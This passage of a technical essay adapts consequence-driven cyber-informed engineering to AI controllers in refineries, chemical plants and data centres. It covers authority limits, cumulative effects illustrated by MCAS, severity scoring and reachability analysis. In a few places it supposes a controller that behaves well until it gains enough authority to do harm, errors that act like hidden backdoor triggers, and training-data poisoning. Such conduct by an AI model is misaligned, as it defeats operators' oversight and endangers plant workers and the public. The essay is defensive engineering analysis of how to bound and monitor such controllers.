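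A configuration change can move the same policy from one level to another. Imubit's *AI Process Optimization* explains that the company's refinery controller preferably works through a plant's existing advanced process control, software that coordinates the setpoints of many loops. The controller can also write directly to the distributed control system (DCS), the computers that run the plant's ordinary control loops. An analyst who works out the worst case for the first arrangement learns little about the worst case for the second.

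Owners also tend to give controllers more authority over time. At the German chemical company Evonik, operators review a model's recommendations before adjusting the process, and the company is developing a way to send the model's results to its control systems automatically, according to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*. Google has already moved from recommendations to automatic control in its data centres.

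### Controllers in service

From 2016 Google used a learned system to recommend cooling settings to data-centre staff. The staff found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the system could do it itself. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system that followed. Every five minutes, software in the cloud reads thousands of sensors, predicts the energy use of many possible actions and sends the best permitted ones back to the data centre. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), the system controls fans, ventilation and other cooling machinery. The software checks each action against a list of safety constraints, and the local control system checks it again against its own. Google deliberately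 kept the system within a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings, but it still cut cooling energy by about 30 per cent on average.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count this system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because no public primary source rules out predictive control. Luo and colleagues call their own reinforcement-learning algorithm similar to Google's. The distinction doesn't affect command authority, since fans respond to a command whatever algorithm produced it.

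Google's two checks and those at the two chiller plants are all software. Control at the chiller plants returns automatically to the old rule-based program if the learned controller violates a constraint by too much or produces no command. Only a person can switch the learned controller back on, so it can't cycle in and out of service unattended.

Yokogawa's chemical plant controller has more direct authority. It runs a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by boiling point, at a Japanese plant formerly owned by JSR and now by ENEOS Materials. In early 2022 it ran the column for 35 days without a manual takeover, and Yokogawa (2023) announced its formal adoption after almost a year of field testing. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that the controller sets two valves that operators used to adjust about every 15 minutes.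 For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted, before the plant let it set the valves directly. Rule-based limits restrict its commands, the DCS alarms and interlocks remain active, and an operator can stop it at any time. Steam use fell by about 40 per cent compared with manual control.

After more than four years, the plant reports no problems related to the model. This is the longest record of direct actuator control among these cases, but it covers only one column, and the source is an ENEOS Materials department manager speaking at Yokogawa's conference, in an article that Yokogawa sponsored. The plant chose this column because conventional controllers could not run it, so if the learned controller is stopped, someone has to go back to adjusting two valves every 15 minutes, which some of the people on shift may not have done for years.

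The newer cases are in refining, gas processing and petrochemicals. *Plantwide AI optimisation and beyond* (PTQ, 2025), a trade journal article by Legrande of the refiner Big West Oil and McCloud of Imubit, describes a learned controller at a Utah refinery that processes 36,000 barrels a day. The controller runs a debutaniser, a column that separates lighter hydrocarbons from gasoline. The column was too small and kept flooding, meaning liquid backed up inside and the separation got worse. The controller can adjust two variables, the heat supplied at the bottom of the column and the temperature of the liquid returning at the top. Throughput rose by 2 per cent.

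Operators at Big West can turn the controller off. They may also be able to change its limits, since Imubit's *Operate and monitor AI in production* advertises a screen on which operators update the controller's constraints and its move limits, which cap how much it may change at one time. Operators can use such a screen to adjust the limits when conditions change during a shift, so the authority to analyse is the widest set of limits the screen will accept, not just today's.

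Yokogawa (2025) reports that several learned agents now directly control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The process uses an amine solvent to strip carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide, which is highly toxic, out of natural gas. Initial results show that the plant uses 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam and about 5 per cent less power. Yokogawa doesn't list which settings the agents can change, and this list matters even more with several agents because changes that are harmless alone could be harmful together. For example, one agent might be allowed to cut the solvent flow and another to raise the gas flow, each within a range that is safe by itself. The analyst therefore has to combine the agents' lists and treat them as a single adversary.

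Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (June 2026) describes a live proof of concept at Borouge's petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi, in which AI agents act on the operator's behalf to resolve abnormal situations. The other controllers mostly optimise a plant that is running normally. An agent that handles upsets acts when the plant has the least margin left, so the same range of commands could do more harm. The announcement doesn't give the range of commands the agents can issue.

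| Deployment | What the controller writes | Software limits | Hardware limits described | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | Cooling equipment settings | Separate checks in the cloud and on site | None | On-site rules |
| Two chiller plants | 12 setpoints and equipment counts at one site | 59 constraints on commands, 24 on measurements, building system checks | None | Rule-based program |
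| ENEOS column | Two valves | Rule-based limits, DCS interlocks | Emergency shutdown devices | Manual operation through the DCS |
| Big West debutaniser | Bottom heat and top return temperature | Constraints that users define | None | Operators turn it off |
| Fadhili gas plant | Not listed | Safety functions of the existing control system | None | Not described |

These plants may have hardware even where the entry is blank. A gas plant, for example, almost certainly has relief valves. But a company that announces a learned controller has little reason to mention their size, so a CCE team would have to get it from the plant's own drawings.

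### Authority that isn't on the command list

The influence that Koelemij warned about, which reaches the plant through people and not through a valve or setpoint, is indirect authority.

Alarm settings are one example. The Petromidia refinery in Romania used to generate more than 2 million alarms a month, or about 46 a minute, which was more than anyone could respond to. Oil & Gas Journal's *Digitalization paying off for Rompetrol's Petromidia refinery* describes how engineers used analytical software to find the worst nuisance alarms and then assessed changes to alarm limits, priorities and suppression. The total fell below 50,000 a month. The software was conventional and engineers made the decisions, but a learned system could propose similar changes. If it proposed a thousand changes, and all were sensible except one that suppressed the vessel's 12-bar alarm, a tired reviewer might approve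 them all.

A learned controller can also control maintenance timing. In their 2025 guidance, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners give a fictional example of a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The only risk they mention in it is that staff might replace equipment too early. For a CCE team, wrongly classifying a failing part as healthy is much worse, because the part can stay in service. In the turbine accident that Freeman and colleagues scored, two oil pumps failed to start. A model with authority over test dates could postpone the test that would find such a fault.

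Some operating limits depend on models too. Big West's refinery and Imubit built "inferentials", continuous estimates of quantities that laboratory staff measure only occasionally. The refinery uses them to build its controllers and to decide when product is good enough for the main tanks during a start-up. If an estimate drifts, a limit based on it also moves, even though nobody has changed a setting.

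Even a limit on a direct measurement can shift in this way. At one of the chiller plants, the water in the shared supply pipe had to stay at or below 45 °F. A sensor inside one chiller read 2 °F higher than the sensor in the pipe. The learned controller began setting that chiller to 47 °F, and at that setting the pipe sensor read exactly 45 °F. Luo and colleagues present this as a useful correction for poor calibration, and it probably was. But if the pipe sensor had been the wrong one, the water would have been at 47 °F while the controller still satisfied every constraint.

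People also adjust limits in response to a controller's behaviour. At the chiller plants, both the learned controller and the old one kept breaking certain limits, and the team worked with Trane to fix those that were too tight. Google planned to widen its system's operating range as the technology matured. Both decisions are reasonable, but they mean that a controller can gain authority by behaving well. If a controller might behave well only until it has enough authority to do damage, the analyst should examine the widest range the owner expects to grant, as well as the initial one.

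The analyst can list indirect authority alongside valves and setpoints. An alarm limit that software may move between 11 and 12.5 bar is a writable quantity with a range, and so is a test date that a model may postpone by up to 30 days. If nobody can state the range, the analyst has to assume that the alarm never sounds and the test never happens.

### Limits that reset

The controller can get around the vessel's five-minute limit by repeating commands. Suppose the pressure has reached 16 bar, the relief valve is open, and nothing downstream is drawing steam. The controller opens the steam valve fully for five minutes, which adds 83 kilograms. It then reduces the valve to 60 per cent for one minute. Steam now flows in at 1.8 tonnes an hour and out at 2, so the vessel loses about 3 kilograms before the controller opens the valve fully again. Each six-minute cycle adds about 80 kilograms, or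 about 800 an hour, although no single command breaks the rule. Cumulative authority is the total effect that a controller can build up through repeated commands, each within its limit.

The best-known case of cumulative authority is the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) in Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, a fixed control law that involved no machine learning. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. One activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees a second, which takes a little over nine seconds. Boeing had raised this limit from 0.6 degrees during development. If the pilots corrected the movement with the trim switches on their control columns, MCAS reset. If the sensor still gave a high reading five seconds later, MCAS could activate again and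 move the stabiliser by up to another 2.5 degrees.

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing all 157 people aboard. Ethiopia's preliminary accident report records how the automatic nose-down trim moved the stabiliser. The angle-of-attack sensor on one side was giving a false high reading. The stabiliser started at 4.6 units, where a unit is about one degree and zero is close to the nose-down end of the scale. The first activation moved it to 2.1. The pilots brought it back only to 2.4, and five seconds later a second activation moved it to 0.4 before they interrupted it.

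If each activation moves the stabiliser by $A$ and the pilots restore only $r$ between activations, the total movement after $n$ activations is

$$nA - (n-1)r.$$

With $A = 2.5$ and $r = 0.3$, two activations add up to 4.7 units, slightly more than the 4.6 available. Without the interruption, the second activation could have run the stabiliser to the end of its scale. The crew then switched off the electric trim. Minutes later, after they had used it again, a last activation moved the stabiliser from 2.3 to 1.0 in about five seconds, and the aircraft dived.

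The pilots of Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, countered MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation and trim it out. If they had always done so completely, $r$ would have equalled $A$ and the total would never have exceeded one activation. Only the pilots' corrections, and nothing in the software, limited the total movement. In the redesign that US regulators approved in 2020, MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once for each high-angle event, and can't move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract by pulling on the control column.

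Learned controllers often have limits of the same kind. A move limit caps each change and leaves the total open. If the vessel's pressure setpoint may rise by 0.2 bar every five minutes and has no absolute maximum, the controller can take it from 10 to 16 bar in 30 moves, or two and a half hours. An absolute range would stop that. It would not stop repeated swings within the range, which need a budget over time, such as

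$$\sum_{k=t-w+1}^{t} |u_k - u_{k-1}| \le B,$$

where $w$ is the number of steps in the period and $B$ is the total movement allowed in it. The count also has to survive a restart, a change of mode or an operator's correction, because a budget that starts again after each of these events has the weakness that MCAS had.

### What the joint guidance asks for

In December 2025 nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre, published voluntary advice for owners of critical infrastructure. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, and focuses on machine learning, language models and AI agents.

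The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system and the AI system has no lasting connection into the plant's network. This works well for a system that only advises, but a closed-loop controller has to send commands back, and the guidance has little detail on how that return path should work or which quantities it should carry. One possible answer is Big West's arrangement, in which the copy of the controller that runs the column sits on site, isolated from the cloud system used for training.

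The agencies tell owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice, and they say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The advice about active control is hard to apply. At one decision every five minutes, the chiller controller makes 288 decisions a day, each covering up to 12 quantities. A person who had to approve them all would soon approve them without reading, and the agencies also warn that people who rely too much on AI miss safety information. Google automated its system because manual approval was such a burden. The agencies suggest adding points for human intervention at safety thresholds where AI updates control logic, but they leave owners to decide which commands should need approval. A written list of what the controller may command would help. The owner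 could let routine commands through and require approval for any change to the list.

The agencies want every process that uses AI to be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control, with thresholds that trigger the change. They also ask owners to update their existing safety procedures to cover the new ways an AI system can fail and how to bypass it. Reverting assumes the old method can take over from whatever state the learned controller has left the plant in. A PID controller that takes over the vessel at 11 bar will bring it back to 10, but it may be too late if the relief valve is already open and too small. The ENEOS column has no automatic method to revert to, and the agencies warn that people lose manual skills when they rely on AI.

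The guidance calls for safe operating bounds and logs of what the AI system does, but not for a record of each command's range, rate and duration or a limit on the cumulative effect of repeated commands. An owner could therefore follow it carefully and still approve the vessel's five-minute limit, because every entry in the log would be within bounds while the steam built up.

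## How the four phases of the analysis change

Once an owner has written down what a learned controller can command, a CCE team can analyze the controller using the same four phases it uses for an intruder, although Idaho National Laboratory didn't design them for that. Phases 1 and 4 mostly concern the plant and need fairly small changes, while Phases 2 and 3 need larger ones.

### Phase 1: scoring the events

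The team still starts by agreeing on which outcomes would be unacceptable and collecting events that could produce them. It then removes events that no command within the controller's authority could cause, which usually leaves a shorter list than the screening for intruders, where the team removes only events that no digital means could cause. The team keeps both lists because intruders remain a threat to the plant.

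Freeman and colleagues score each remaining event on six criteria: the area affected, the duration, the breadth of the attack, the owner's confidence in the integrity of the restored system, safety, and cost. On each criterion an event gets 0, 1, 3 or 5 points, for no, low, medium or high impact. A weight, typically from 1 to 3, reflects how much the organisation cares about that criterion. With the weights that the laboratory's engineers and electricity specialists chose for their example, the severity score is

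$$S = 100 \times \frac{3A + 3D + 3B + 2I + 2F + C}{70}$$

where $A$ is area, $D$ duration, $B$ breadth, $I$ integrity, $F$ safety and $C$ cost. The weights add up to 14, so an event with 5 points on everything reaches 70.

Their worked example is the steam turbine that ran down without lubricating oil. The plant could still serve its customers by other means, so area scored low. The outage probably lasted more than a month, so duration scored high. Breadth scored medium because several systems might have been affected and the same thing could happen at the utility's other plants. Integrity also scored medium because managers would have had to treat the control system as compromised until a forensic examination cleared it. The risk to people on site was low, and the $42 million loss would take years to recover. The total was $3 + 15 + 9 + 6 + 2 + 3 = 38$ points, or 54 per cent.

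The last column of the table rescores the event, assuming that a learned controller with authority over the oil pumps caused the same damage and that the utility runs copies of this controller at many plants.

| Criterion and weight | What earns 5 points | Lube-oil event | Same event, shared controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area (3) | More than 1,500 megawatts of firm load lost | 1 | 1 |
| Duration (3) | Supply out for more than a month | 5 | 5 |
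| Breadth (3) | Many elements hit, recovery time unknown | 3 | 5 |
| Integrity (2) | Owner can restore the system but doesn't trust the result | 3 | 5 |
| Safety (2) | Possible loss of life | 1 | 1 |
| Cost (1) | Liquidity crisis, possible bankruptcy | 3 | 3 |
| Total out of 70 | | 38 (54%) | 48 (69%) |

Breadth rises because many plants run the same controller. Freeman and colleagues warn that if a utility buys all its remote terminal units from one vendor, a single attack on that model could damage more units than its staff can repair. They also describe a worm that spreads from one smart meter to the next and disconnects customers. Owners install every copy of the controller themselves, so it doesn't have to spread as a worm does. Identical copies issue the same command in the same state, and a heatwave or a bad update could put many plants in that state on the same day.

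The 5 for breadth is debatable. The laboratory's threshold is operational effects at many sites, so if only one plant has failed, 3 is the better score and the total drops to 42 points, or 60 per cent. The area score of 1, on the other hand, depends on the utility being able to replace the lost power. The turbine in the example was rated at 178 megawatts. If ten like it failed together and the utility could replace none of the power, the loss of 1,780 megawatts would raise the area score to 5 and the total to 60 points, or 86 per cent.

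The integrity score rises because it's harder to regain confidence in a trained model than in a hacked computer. After an intrusion, investigators can compare the software with a clean copy, find what the intruder changed and put the original back. If the policy itself was at fault, the clean copy has the same fault, so reinstalling it doesn't help. Investigators may find the reading that set off the bad command, but the network has no single line they can correct. Retraining produces a different policy, which may behave badly where the old one behaved well.

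If each site has a conventional controller that staff know and trust, the owner can run the plant without the model and be confident in the restored system, so the integrity score falls to 1. The event then scores 40 points, or 57 per cent, which is 8 points lower than it would be without a tested fallback.

If a team can't judge how long confidence would take to return, Freeman and colleagues allow it to leave out the integrity criterion and reduce the maximum score to match, but they warn that this makes the score less valid. In the shared-controller case, leaving out integrity gives 38 out of 60, or 63 per cent instead of 69, so the event would look milder because of the team's uncertainty.

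The weights need attention too, because they come from electric utilities, while many learned controllers in service run chemical plants and refineries. Suppose the steam-heated vessel bursts and kills someone but customers lose no power. With 5 for safety, 1 each for breadth, integrity and cost, and 0 for area and duration, the event scores 16 points, or 23 per cent of the maximum. Few plant owners would accept a ranking that put a fatal explosion so low. Freeman and colleagues tell organisations to choose criteria and weights that match their own priorities, and a chemical company would have to do so before its scores were much use.

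### Phase 2: what the plant takes on trust

The team still works backwards from the component that has to operate wrongly. On the vessel, it traces a path from the steam valve to the control system, the gateway computer and the controller. If the controller is a conventional program, the path more or less ends at code that an engineer can read and a list of people who can change it. If the controller is learned, the path continues to everything that shaped the network's weights, so unverified trust has to include the training data, the simulator, the channel that delivers new versions of the model, and any sensor that the controller shares with a protective device.

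The team should find out who recorded the training data, which operating conditions are missing from it, and who could have altered it. Huang and Zhu's attacker had to falsify very little, so a rough check of averages may not reveal tampering.

The simulator deserves the same scrutiny as plant equipment. Engineers can compare its predictions with measurements from normal operation, but the conditions that matter most for an HCE are usually ones the plant has never been in, such as the vessel with its relief valve open and the steam valve stuck at full. The simulator's behaviour in those conditions is unverified trust unless somebody derives it from the physics or tests it on a rig.

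According to Freeman and colleagues, an adversary in the 2014 Havex campaign used the **update channel**, altering update packages for industrial equipment to reach machines that had no internet connection. The hotel controller would open a similar channel every night, when it can replace its own policy. That channel could also deliver a bad policy that nobody had tampered with.

Many owners will know little about the AI in the products they buy. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, note that smaller electric utilities often buy products with the AI already built in, and can rarely persuade a supplier to change them. Some suppliers will go out of business while their equipment is still in use. Developers may also start from a large model that another company trained and adapt only its final layers, a form of transfer learning. In that case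 the utility relies on training data that its supplier may never have seen.

**Shared sensors** are the easiest of the four to check. On the Phase 2 diagram, the team can draw a line from each sensor to every device that reads it. The team should separate any sensor with lines to both the controller and an alarm.

The finished description also goes out of date faster. CISA and its partners list process model drift among the main risks of AI in control systems, and drift can happen without an intruder or a software change. As pipes foul and valves wear, a policy that suited the plant two years ago may no longer suit it. An owner could reasonably repeat Phase 2 after every retraining and every major equipment change.

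Freeman and colleagues warn that the finished description would help an attacker, and tell teams to restrict it to people who need it. This advice matters for AI agents that can search a plant's documents, because they might find the team's description of how to wreck the plant. Under the policy-as-adversary assumption, keeping the description from the agent doesn't improve the verdict, since the analyst already treats the controller as knowing everything the analyst knows, but it's still a precaution that takes little effort.

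### Phase 3: what the controller doesn't have to steal

Phase 3 changes most. Freeman and colleagues describe three tasks for a saboteur: developing a payload (the software or commands that do the damage), getting access to the control system, and delivering the payload to the right device. The team also lists the saboteur's critical needs, which are the information and equipment to acquire first. A learned controller already has most of these or can do without them.

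| What an intruder must obtain | The controller's position |
|---|---|
| A way in, through the network, a person or a supplier | Already in, for every quantity on its list |
| Makes, firmware and protocols of the target devices | Not needed, because the interface translates its commands |
| Engineering documents and spare equipment to develop a payload | Not needed, because an ordinary command does the damage |
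| A route for delivering the payload | Already has one |
| Readings that show when the plant is vulnerable | Has some of them |
| Control of the components that cause the event | Limited to its command authority |
| A trigger that acts at the right moment | Any reading it receives can serve |

That leaves observation, authority and timing, so a scenario for a controller can be short. On the vessel, the controller observes the pressure, has authority over the steam valve from shut to fully open, and does most harm if it opens the valve just after the last downstream user stops drawing steam. An engineer can work out that timing by hand, but on a plant with dozens of commands the worst timing is much harder to work out, and software has to search for it.

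Analysts should determine the controller's authority, meaning what it can command, from the devices as well as from the controller's specification. Freeman and colleagues cite a hypothetical attack by Reid Wightman on variable frequency drives, which set the speed of electric motors. Each drive has a skip frequency, a speed it must avoid because the machine would vibrate dangerously. The attack would rewrite this value, which Wightman found was writable in many cases. A learned controller that can send only speed commands can't carry out this attack, because the drive will still skip the dangerous speed. But if its connection can write to any field on the drive, the skip frequency belongs on the list of quantities it can command, even if no designer meant the controller to use it.

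A learned controller most resembles a sophisticated attack in its timing. The simplest trigger in the laboratory's account is a logic bomb, which goes off at a set date or time. A state trigger waits until the process reaches a particular condition, and the attacker has to build it for one specific plant, perhaps with expert help. A learned policy assigns a command to every combination of readings, so a mistake for some combinations works like a state trigger that nobody designed. The readings that set it off may be ordinary, and tests can miss it for the same reason they miss a backdoor.

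If a scenario depends on a condition the controller can't observe, that is a reason to rank it lower, but not enough reason to delete it. The controller on the vessel has no reading that shows whether the relief valve is in service, so it can't wait until someone removes that valve for repair before opening the steam valve. It could still open the steam valve during the repair by coincidence.

**Detection loses most of its usual signals.** In CCE, the list of critical needs also provides what Freeman and colleagues call tripwires. An unusual request for a drawing that an attacker would need, for example, is a warning. Miller and Freeman (2020), in *CCE Phase 4*, list a missing shipment of critical components and an attack on a supplier as other possible signs. They report that one Ukrainian power company found an intruder in its corporate network months before the 2015 blackout, and that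 disrupting the intruder may have spared the company. A controller that is already in place does not request drawings or intercept shipments, so of the signs that Miller and Freeman list, only the "unexplained behavior of critical systems" remains.

Looking for unexplained behaviour by comparing the learned controller's commands with the old controller's is likely to produce many false alarms, because owners install learned controllers to get different behaviour. The chiller controller's correction for a badly calibrated sensor would probably have triggered one.

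Physical quantities make better signs. The controller that gets around the vessel's five-minute limit adds about 80 kilograms of steam every six minutes. A monitor that subtracts the steam leaving from the steam entering, and sounds an alarm at a surplus of 200 kilograms, would go off during the third opening, a little over 14 minutes after the start, regardless of why the controller was opening the valve. Other useful signs include the total distance a valve travels in a day, how quickly the plant could reach a limit from its present state, and every activation of an interlock or relief valve. The monitor needs its own flow meters, because a faulty reading from a shared meter could affect both it and the controller.

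Physical signs give much less warning than tripwires. The Ukrainian company had months, while an operator of the vessel would have minutes. This is a strong reason to rely more on protection and less on detection when the controller is the adversary.

### Phase 4: removing the possibility

Miller and Freeman put protection ahead of detection, response and recovery. *Restoring Trust* borrows a finer ranking from workplace safety. *Adapting Traditional Hazards Analysis Methods to Address Cyber Risks* (Wright, Everett and colleagues, 2025) lists its levels as elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls and personal protective equipment. For a learned controller, this ranking suggests first removing authority from the controller, then resizing equipment, then adding independent protection, and monitoring only what is left.

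An owner can often remove some of a controller's authority with little loss. The vessel's controller never used the top 40 per cent of the steam valve's range in testing, so it probably doesn't need that range. The owner could limit the valve's opening or restrict the controller to setpoints between 8 and 12 bar. The causes a limit covers depend on where it is placed. A limit in the separate control system still works if an intruder seizes the gateway, whereas a limit coded on the gateway does not. A mechanical stop on the valve works even if the intruder reaches the control system too.

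Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE)*, which summarizes a database of engineered controls, describes controls that act at both "the physical and algorithmic levels". For a learned controller, the analysis should credit an algorithmic control only if neither the controller nor anything sent through its update channel can rewrite that control.

Some controllers need most of their authority to do their job. Limiting the ENEOS controller to setpoints for a conventional loop, for example, would defeat its purpose. In such cases the team would change the equipment instead. On the vessel, whoever or whatever controls the steam valve, it can't overwhelm a relief valve that vents 2 tonnes an hour if it admits no more than that. A cold vessel would take longer to heat, though. If neither change is possible, the team would turn to a protective device with its own sensor, such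 as the second shut-off valve that closes at 14 bar. The surplus-steam alarm comes last, because it only helps if someone responds in time.

Miller and Freeman warn that any design change can introduce new risks and needs its own review. Operators might remove a stop that slowed every start-up, much as the alumina plant's staff disabled their relief valves.

Two of the four factors that Miller and Freeman suggest for ranking countermeasures, whether attackers have used a technique before and how difficult it would be, don't apply to a learned controller. The dangerous command takes the controller no more skill than a safe one. A better criterion is how many conditions have to coincide before the command does harm. If the steam valve can overfill the vessel whenever demand stops, that scenario should come before one that also requires a failed sensor and a relief valve out for repair.

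Response gets easier because operators can switch a controller off without having to find and expel an intruder. Recovery depends on the fallback, which owners should practise using before they need it. Stewart and colleagues suggest this kind of arrangement for high-consequence actions in the power grid. For example, they think AI may need fallback and manual modes when it is used for autonomous protection. They would allow more automation for low-consequence jobs such as customers' energy reports.

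It also matters when an owner considers these measures. *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) gives electric utilities a five-step method for deciding whether to adopt AI. The second step sorts possible uses into four levels of consequence, but the utility does not evaluate engineering controls until the fifth, after it has decided whether to build, buy or work with a partner. This order probably does little harm for the analytical assistants that the workbook emphasises, but the fifth step is late for a controller that writes to the plant, because the purchase may already have settled which quantities the controller can change.

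### Joining CCE to standard hazard analysis

Most plants that could use CCE already do hazard analysis, a structured search for what could go wrong and which safeguards would stop it. Wright and colleagues examined how six hazard analysis methods could incorporate cyber-informed engineering, the broader approach behind CCE, which builds protection against digital sabotage into the engineering. They compared each method with the 12 principles of cyber-informed engineering, such as designing around consequences and simplifying systems.

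- **Hazard and operability study (HAZOP).** A team goes through the process with guide words such as "more", "less", "none" and "reverse" to find deviations. Wright and colleagues would apply the same words to information flows. For a learned controller, a team could ask what happens if the setpoint is too high, too low or missing.
- **Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA).** Analysts estimate how often accidents start and use diagrams of failures to calculate how often they end badly.
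- **Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA).** Engineers list how each component might fail and multiply ratings for severity, occurrence and detection. This suits learned controllers poorly, because a controller can issue a dangerous command without any component having failed.
- **System-theoretic process analysis (STPA).** Analysts look for unsafe control actions, commands that lead to a hazard because someone or something gives, withholds, mistimes or prolongs them.
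- **Hazard and consequence analysis for digital systems (HAZCADS).** This combines STPA with PRA. It also relies on past failure data, and a newly trained policy has none.
- **Layers of protection analysis (LOPA).** Analysts multiply the frequency of a starting event by the probability that each independent safeguard fails when needed.

STPA matched seven of the 12 principles, more than any other method. It also fits a learned controller best, because an unsafe control action can occur without a broken part or an attacker. On the vessel, unsafe control actions would include opening the steam valve while nobody is drawing steam, leaving it open as the pressure rises, and holding it fully open for more than five minutes. Wright and colleagues caution that STPA is hard to apply to large systems, that its results depend heavily on the analyst's training, and that in practice analysts may assume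 safety controls will work as intended.

The most useful rule is that analysts should give "no or low credit" to any safeguard that an attacker could reach through a digital path, because reliability figures come from ordinary operation, where nobody is trying to defeat the device.

LOPA shows how much this can matter. Suppose that the owner has fitted the smaller steam valve, so the vessel is in danger only if the relief valve fails to open. Suppose also that a control fault opens the steam valve fully once in ten years, that the alarm and operator fail one time in ten, and that the safety instrumented system and the relief valve each fail one time in a hundred. These are invented figures, but the calculation is standard:

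$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 10^{-6} \text{ per year},$$

or one rupture in a million years. If an intruder can reach both the alarm and the safety instrumented system, both lose their credit, and the result is $0.1 \times 0.01 = 10^{-3}$, a thousand times worse. A learned controller that shares the alarm's pressure sensor, but has no connection to the safety system, falls in between at $10^{-5}$. The analyst can take the reach of the controller straight from its authority list and the Phase 2 diagram.

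The first figure in the product, once in ten years, is the hardest to defend. Wright and colleagues argue that analysts can't assign probabilities to deliberate attacks and should judge them by feasibility instead. A learned controller's mistakes aren't deliberate, but a newly trained policy has no failure record from which to estimate how often it will err. Analysts should treat the once-in-ten-years figure as a guess, but they can keep the reliability figure for the relief valve because the controller can't reach it.

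It is less clear whether the report allows for a source of harm that isn't malicious. Wright and colleagues define cyber-informed engineering as a way to reduce malicious harm by digital means, and most of their discussion concerns attackers. But their first principle covers digital functions that someone manipulates "unintentionally or intentionally". They also distinguish chance failures from the deliberate acts that hazard analysis usually leaves out. A learned controller's error fits neither description well, because nobody intends it but it recurs whenever the same state recurs. An analyst who treats it as a chance failure will multiply probabilities that may not apply. It is more cautious to treat the error like a deliberate act and give no credit to safeguards within the controller's reach. None of their worked examples, which range from a reactor to a railway signalling system, involves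 a learned controller.

Other work from the laboratory comes closer. Stewart and colleagues want engineering controls and redundancy around AI to prevent systemic failure, which doesn't presuppose an attacker. Stolworthy (2026), in *Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Electric Grid Operations*, warns that AI near operational decisions creates new routes to serious consequences, including problems with model integrity and with how people work alongside automation. The laboratory has also started a programme to find and reduce the risks of AI in grid management. Huffman (2025), in *TAIGR*, describes the programme as the first of its kind. These sources state concerns and intentions but don't provide a procedure.

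Wright and colleagues also found that none of the six methods covers supply chain security. For a plant that buys its controller, that gap includes the training data, any third-party base model and every update, so a hazard study alone would miss much of what Phase 2 has to examine.

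## Searching for the command sequences that cause harm

On a plant with dozens of commands, the people doing a hazard study may not think of the most damaging combination. Software can look for it by simulating many command sequences. Sometimes an engineer can prove that no permitted sequence leads to a high-consequence event.

### The reachable set

The reachable set contains every plant state that some permitted sequence of commands can produce. In the notation of the pass condition, it is

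$$\mathcal{R}_T = \{\,x_t \;:\; x_0 \in X_0,\ u \in \mathcal{U},\ t \le T\,\}.$$

The plant passes if this set, $\mathcal{R}_T$, shares no states with $H$, the set of states that amount to an HCE ($\mathcal{R}_T \cap H = \varnothing$). Otherwise, at least one permitted command history ends in an HCE and the plant fails.

Suppose the vessel is at 16 bar with its relief valve open, and can hold another 250 kilograms of steam before it ruptures. With the steam valve fully open and nothing downstream drawing steam, the surplus grows by 1 tonne an hour, or about 17 kilograms a minute. Within ten minutes the controller can add at most 167 kilograms, so the reachable set does not include a rupture, but within 15 minutes it can add all 250 kilograms and rupture the vessel. The result therefore depends on the period $T$, and an analyst who picks too short a period can pass a dangerous plant.

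Searching can miss real harm, while attempting a proof can raise false alarms. Each simulated command history gives one path through the reachable set. If the path ends in $H$, the harm is reachable, provided that the model is right. Even if a million paths end safely, the next one may not. A proof has to cover every history, so analysts usually calculate a larger, simpler set that is certain to contain the reachable set. If the larger set doesn't overlap $H$, neither does the reachable set. If it does, the danger may be real or may come from the simplification.

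A one-line proof shows that no sequence of commands can build up a surplus of steam in the vessel. A mechanical stop at 60 per cent limits the steam valve to 1.8 tonnes an hour, and the relief valve can vent 2 tonnes an hour.

### Treating the command as hostile

Reachability analysis is the general method for calculating such sets. Control engineers mostly use it to ask whether a well-meaning controller can keep a plant safe despite disturbances such as the weather. Here the command itself is the hostile input. The analyst starts from the disaster and works backwards:

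$$B_0 = H, \qquad B_{k+1} = B_k \cup \{\,x : f(x,u) \in B_k \text{ for some permitted } u\,\}.$$

$B_k$ holds every state from which some choice of commands leads to the HCE within $k$ steps. For a controller designed to avoid the HCE, "some" would become "every", because such a controller would reach the HCE only when no command could prevent it.

The backward sets also show how early a protection has to act. If an operator needs five minutes to respond, the alarm has to sound before the surplus passes 167 kilograms. An alarm at 200 kilograms would leave the operator three minutes.

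Calculating $B_k$ becomes harder as the number of variables grows. A common method divides each quantity into, say, 100 values and checks every combination. Three quantities give a million combinations and ten give $10^{20}$, which is too many for any computer to check. Limits on authority add more quantities, because a five-minute limit requires a timer and a movement budget requires a running total. Methods that enclose the states in boxes or similar shapes can handle many more variables when the plant responds in proportion to its commands. But boiling, valves that reach the end of their travel and interlocks that switch on and off all break that proportion, and the boxes then tend to grow until they touch $H$, whether or not the plant can reach it. For a whole plant, engineers therefore often have to rely on search.

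### Simulating the harmful command directly

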